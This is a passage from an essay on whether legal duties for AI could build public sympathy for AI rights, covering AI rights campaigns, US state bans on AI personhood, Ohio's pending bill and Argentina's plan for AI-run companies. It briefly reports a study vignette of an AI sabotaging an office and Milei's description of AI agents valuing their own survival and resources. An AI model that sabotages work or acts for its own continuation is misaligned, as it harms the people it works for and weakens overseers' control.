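The law might matter more to people who already feel sorry for machines. A user who privately thinks a chatbot can suffer may keep quiet for fear of ridicule. If a court treats a chatbot as a party to a case, that user may expect to be taken more seriously and speak up. Tankard and Paluck note that perceived norms guide behaviour even when opinions stay the same, so a law could help sympathisers organise without adding to their number.

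### Campaigns that began without a verdict

Some groups already campaign for AI rights. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names the AI Rights Institute, the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) and the Sentience Institute, which also runs the AIMS survey. UFAIR compares bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. The Sentience Institute argues that legal rights have helped previously powerless groups of humans and would probably help other sentient beings too. This account of the movement comes from an opponent. Brakel calls AI personhood "a profoundly bad idea" and writes for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI.

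Brakel also describes two displays of sympathy for particular AI systems. In early 2026, supporters of a "Save 4o" campaign objected to OpenAI replacing its 4o model with newer ones, and some called the replacement cruel and a violation of the old model's rights. Over a hundred people attended a funeral for Claude 3 Sonnet after Anthropic retired it. Both companies were withdrawing an old product, not punishing a machine for wrongdoing. People can evidently organise around a machine they think someone has wronged, but both responses began with attachment to the machine.

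The AI rights movement has little public support. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Surveys that ask people to assume an AI is sentient find more support for rights. Still, 11 per cent of voters is millions of people, and a minority that cares strongly about an issue can outweigh a majority that rarely thinks about it.

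### Legislators have responded with bans

According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to rule out legal personhood for AI, and four states have enacted them.

| State and bill | Became law | What it excludes besides AI | What sponsors or supporters wanted to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | March 2022 | Animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Legal rights for nature and animals |
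| North Dakota, HB 1361 | April 2023 | Animals, environmental elements, inanimate objects | Legal rights for rivers; a loss of human dignity |
| Utah, HB 249 | March 2024 | Animals, plants, land, bodies of water, weather and more | Lawsuits on behalf of animals and rivers |
| Tennessee, HB 849 | April 2026 | Algorithms, software, hardware, any machine | AI candidates and chief executives; harmful attachment to chatbots |

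The first three laws had little to do with AI. Tammy Nichols, who sponsored Idaho's law, wanted to stop campaigners from protecting nature by giving it some of a person's legal rights, according to the Associated Press' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'*. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022, according to LegiScan's *Bill Sponsors* (2022), eight months before ChatGPT was released.

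Thomsen (2023), testifying in North Dakota for a Christian-minded lobby group, the North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action, argued that only those with God-given rights should have legal personhood. NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*, a page of arguments for the bill, adds that campaigners wanted personhood for bodies of water in order to limit access to natural resources. The law still counts organisations as persons (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, *House Bill No. 1361*), so the capacity to feel cannot have been the test for personhood.

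KSL's *What is a person?* reports that Walt Brooks, who sponsored Utah's personhood ban, was reacting to the cases of Happy, a zoo elephant whose lawyers had asked New York's highest court to recognise her as a person, and Brazil's Komi Memem River, which a local government had recognised as one. The Utah debate also gives some idea of how legislators treat public sympathy for something that isn't human. Activists wanted the shrinking Great Salt Lake to have a legal right to exist, and about 60 per cent of the 436 residents in a Utah State University survey supported giving the lake its own rights to water. The House nonetheless passed the ban by 58 votes to 11, and the Senate by 19 to 6, as KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports. Supporting water rights for the lake doesn't necessarily mean supporting personhood for it, though, and several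 legislators said they would protect it by other means.

Tennessee's law is the first of the four to deal only with machines. The House vote was 93 to 2, according to FastDemocracy, which tracks state bills. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) sets out the motives of the law's sponsors, Michele Reneau and Mark Pody. They cited attempts to run AI systems for public office, companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, and suicides among people who had formed intense attachments to chatbots. Pody also wanted to separate artificial intelligence from "God-created life". Neither sponsor mentioned anyone putting a machine on trial. They were worried partly about sympathy for machines, because some people had grown too attached to chatbots.

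A pending Ohio bill would make users or developers responsible for any harm that an AI causes, and would bar AI systems from marrying, owning property or making decisions as company officers. Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people from escaping responsibility by blaming the AI. In Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025), he argues that courts must make clear that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". He also cites the belief that only humans are made in the image of God, and says the bill tries to define what will "forever and always be non-sentient".

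The Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, says it would close a loophole that lets companies blame their AI agents. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI firms, says that product liability law already covers defective design and that the new rules would threaten developers' survival. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote.

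If the Ohio bill passed, courts there could hold only people and companies responsible, so the predicted sequence from legal duties to pressure for AI rights would not start. The four enacted laws probably have much the same effect, because something that cannot be a legal person cannot owe legal duties. These laws mainly bind judges, since a legislature can repeal its own law. AI Frontiers notes that they do not address whether AI agents may run a company, which would itself be a legal person.

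### Argentina's non-human corporations

In May 2026, the government of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 company law. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), the bill would allow companies run by AI agents or robots. These companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. Milei hopes to attract technology investment.

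The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* describes the dispute that followed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that courts can jail human executives but not an AI. Milei replied that governments already deter companies with fines, asset seizures and forced closure, and that these penalties would also work on an AI agent that "values its own survival, continuity, or resources". He is describing an AI that has something to lose, but he doesn't claim that losing it would hurt the AI.

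Under this plan, AI systems would gain rights and duties together, even if nobody felt sorry for them. A court can seize a company's assets only if the company is allowed to own some. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, whom AI Frontiers cites, similarly argue that advanced AI systems may need to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them accountable. This is the most direct route from duties to rights because it depends very little on public opinion. However, it produces only the rights that liability requires. Letting an AI own money so that a court can fine it would not protect it from deletion, and Milei includes forced closure among the penalties.

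The bill also holds humans more accountable than Milei's description suggests. Even the most autonomous kind of company would need a human legal representative, and a human founder would have unlimited liability for its obligations when it was set up. According to *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*, the Senate's notice of its first committee session on 24 June, an official told senators that the reform would not change existing civil and criminal liability. Ybarra (2026) reported in *Senado* that the committee debate resumed in August.

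If the bill passes, researchers could repeat Tankard and Paluck's design by surveying Argentines before and after the law takes effect. The survey could ask people whether AI can suffer and how many other Argentines think so. Asking the same questions in Chile or Uruguay would help separate the law's effect from the effect of worldwide AI news.

### Villains, companies and companions

A series of court verdicts against AI systems might make a whole country care less about them. Participants in the study by Manoli and colleagues cared less about AIs in general after reading that one had sabotaged an office. The rise in bias in states that had not legalised same-sex marriage themselves suggests that people may resist a legal change more when it comes from outside their state. A federal ruling that treated AI systems as persons could meet the strongest opposition in states that have banned AI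 personhood.

Brakel raises another reason for anger. A company could create an AI entity, have it take risks the company would not take in its own name, and let it fail when things go wrong. Anyone who saw a verdict against the AI this way would be angry at the company, and would probably pity the people harmed before pitying the AI.

People are at least as likely to remain indifferent to AI. Companies have had legal duties for centuries (Brakel dates modern corporate personhood to the Dutch East India Company in 1602), and people seldom feel sorry for them. Yet companies also have rights, because governments and investors found those rights useful. Harari warns that corporations with no humans behind them could become very successful and lobby politicians. If so, AI-run companies might themselves create the political pressure for AI rights. This is speculation for now, as no country has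 a full legal framework for such companies.

Sympathy may also grow through companionship, without any legal cause. The people who mourned Claude 3 Sonnet were not reacting to a verdict. Claggett cites a Japanese woman who married her AI boyfriend. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has urged developers to resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons. Cory Scott, a cybersecurity specialist who suggested changes to the Ohio bill, wants chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human. If sympathy comes mostly from companionship, rules on chatbot design will affect it more than rules on liability.

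The original prediction looks most plausible for companion chatbots that have legal duties. Suppose a court found such a chatbot at fault for a user's death and ordered its deletion. Most people would probably approve or not care, but users who were already fond of it might see it as a scapegoat for its developer. The campaign to save 4o suggests that some of them would protest, and the ruling would give them what they saw as an injustice to organise around. They would still need to persuade legislators, and the sponsors of Tennessee's ban treated people's attachment to chatbots as a reason to refuse AI legal status.
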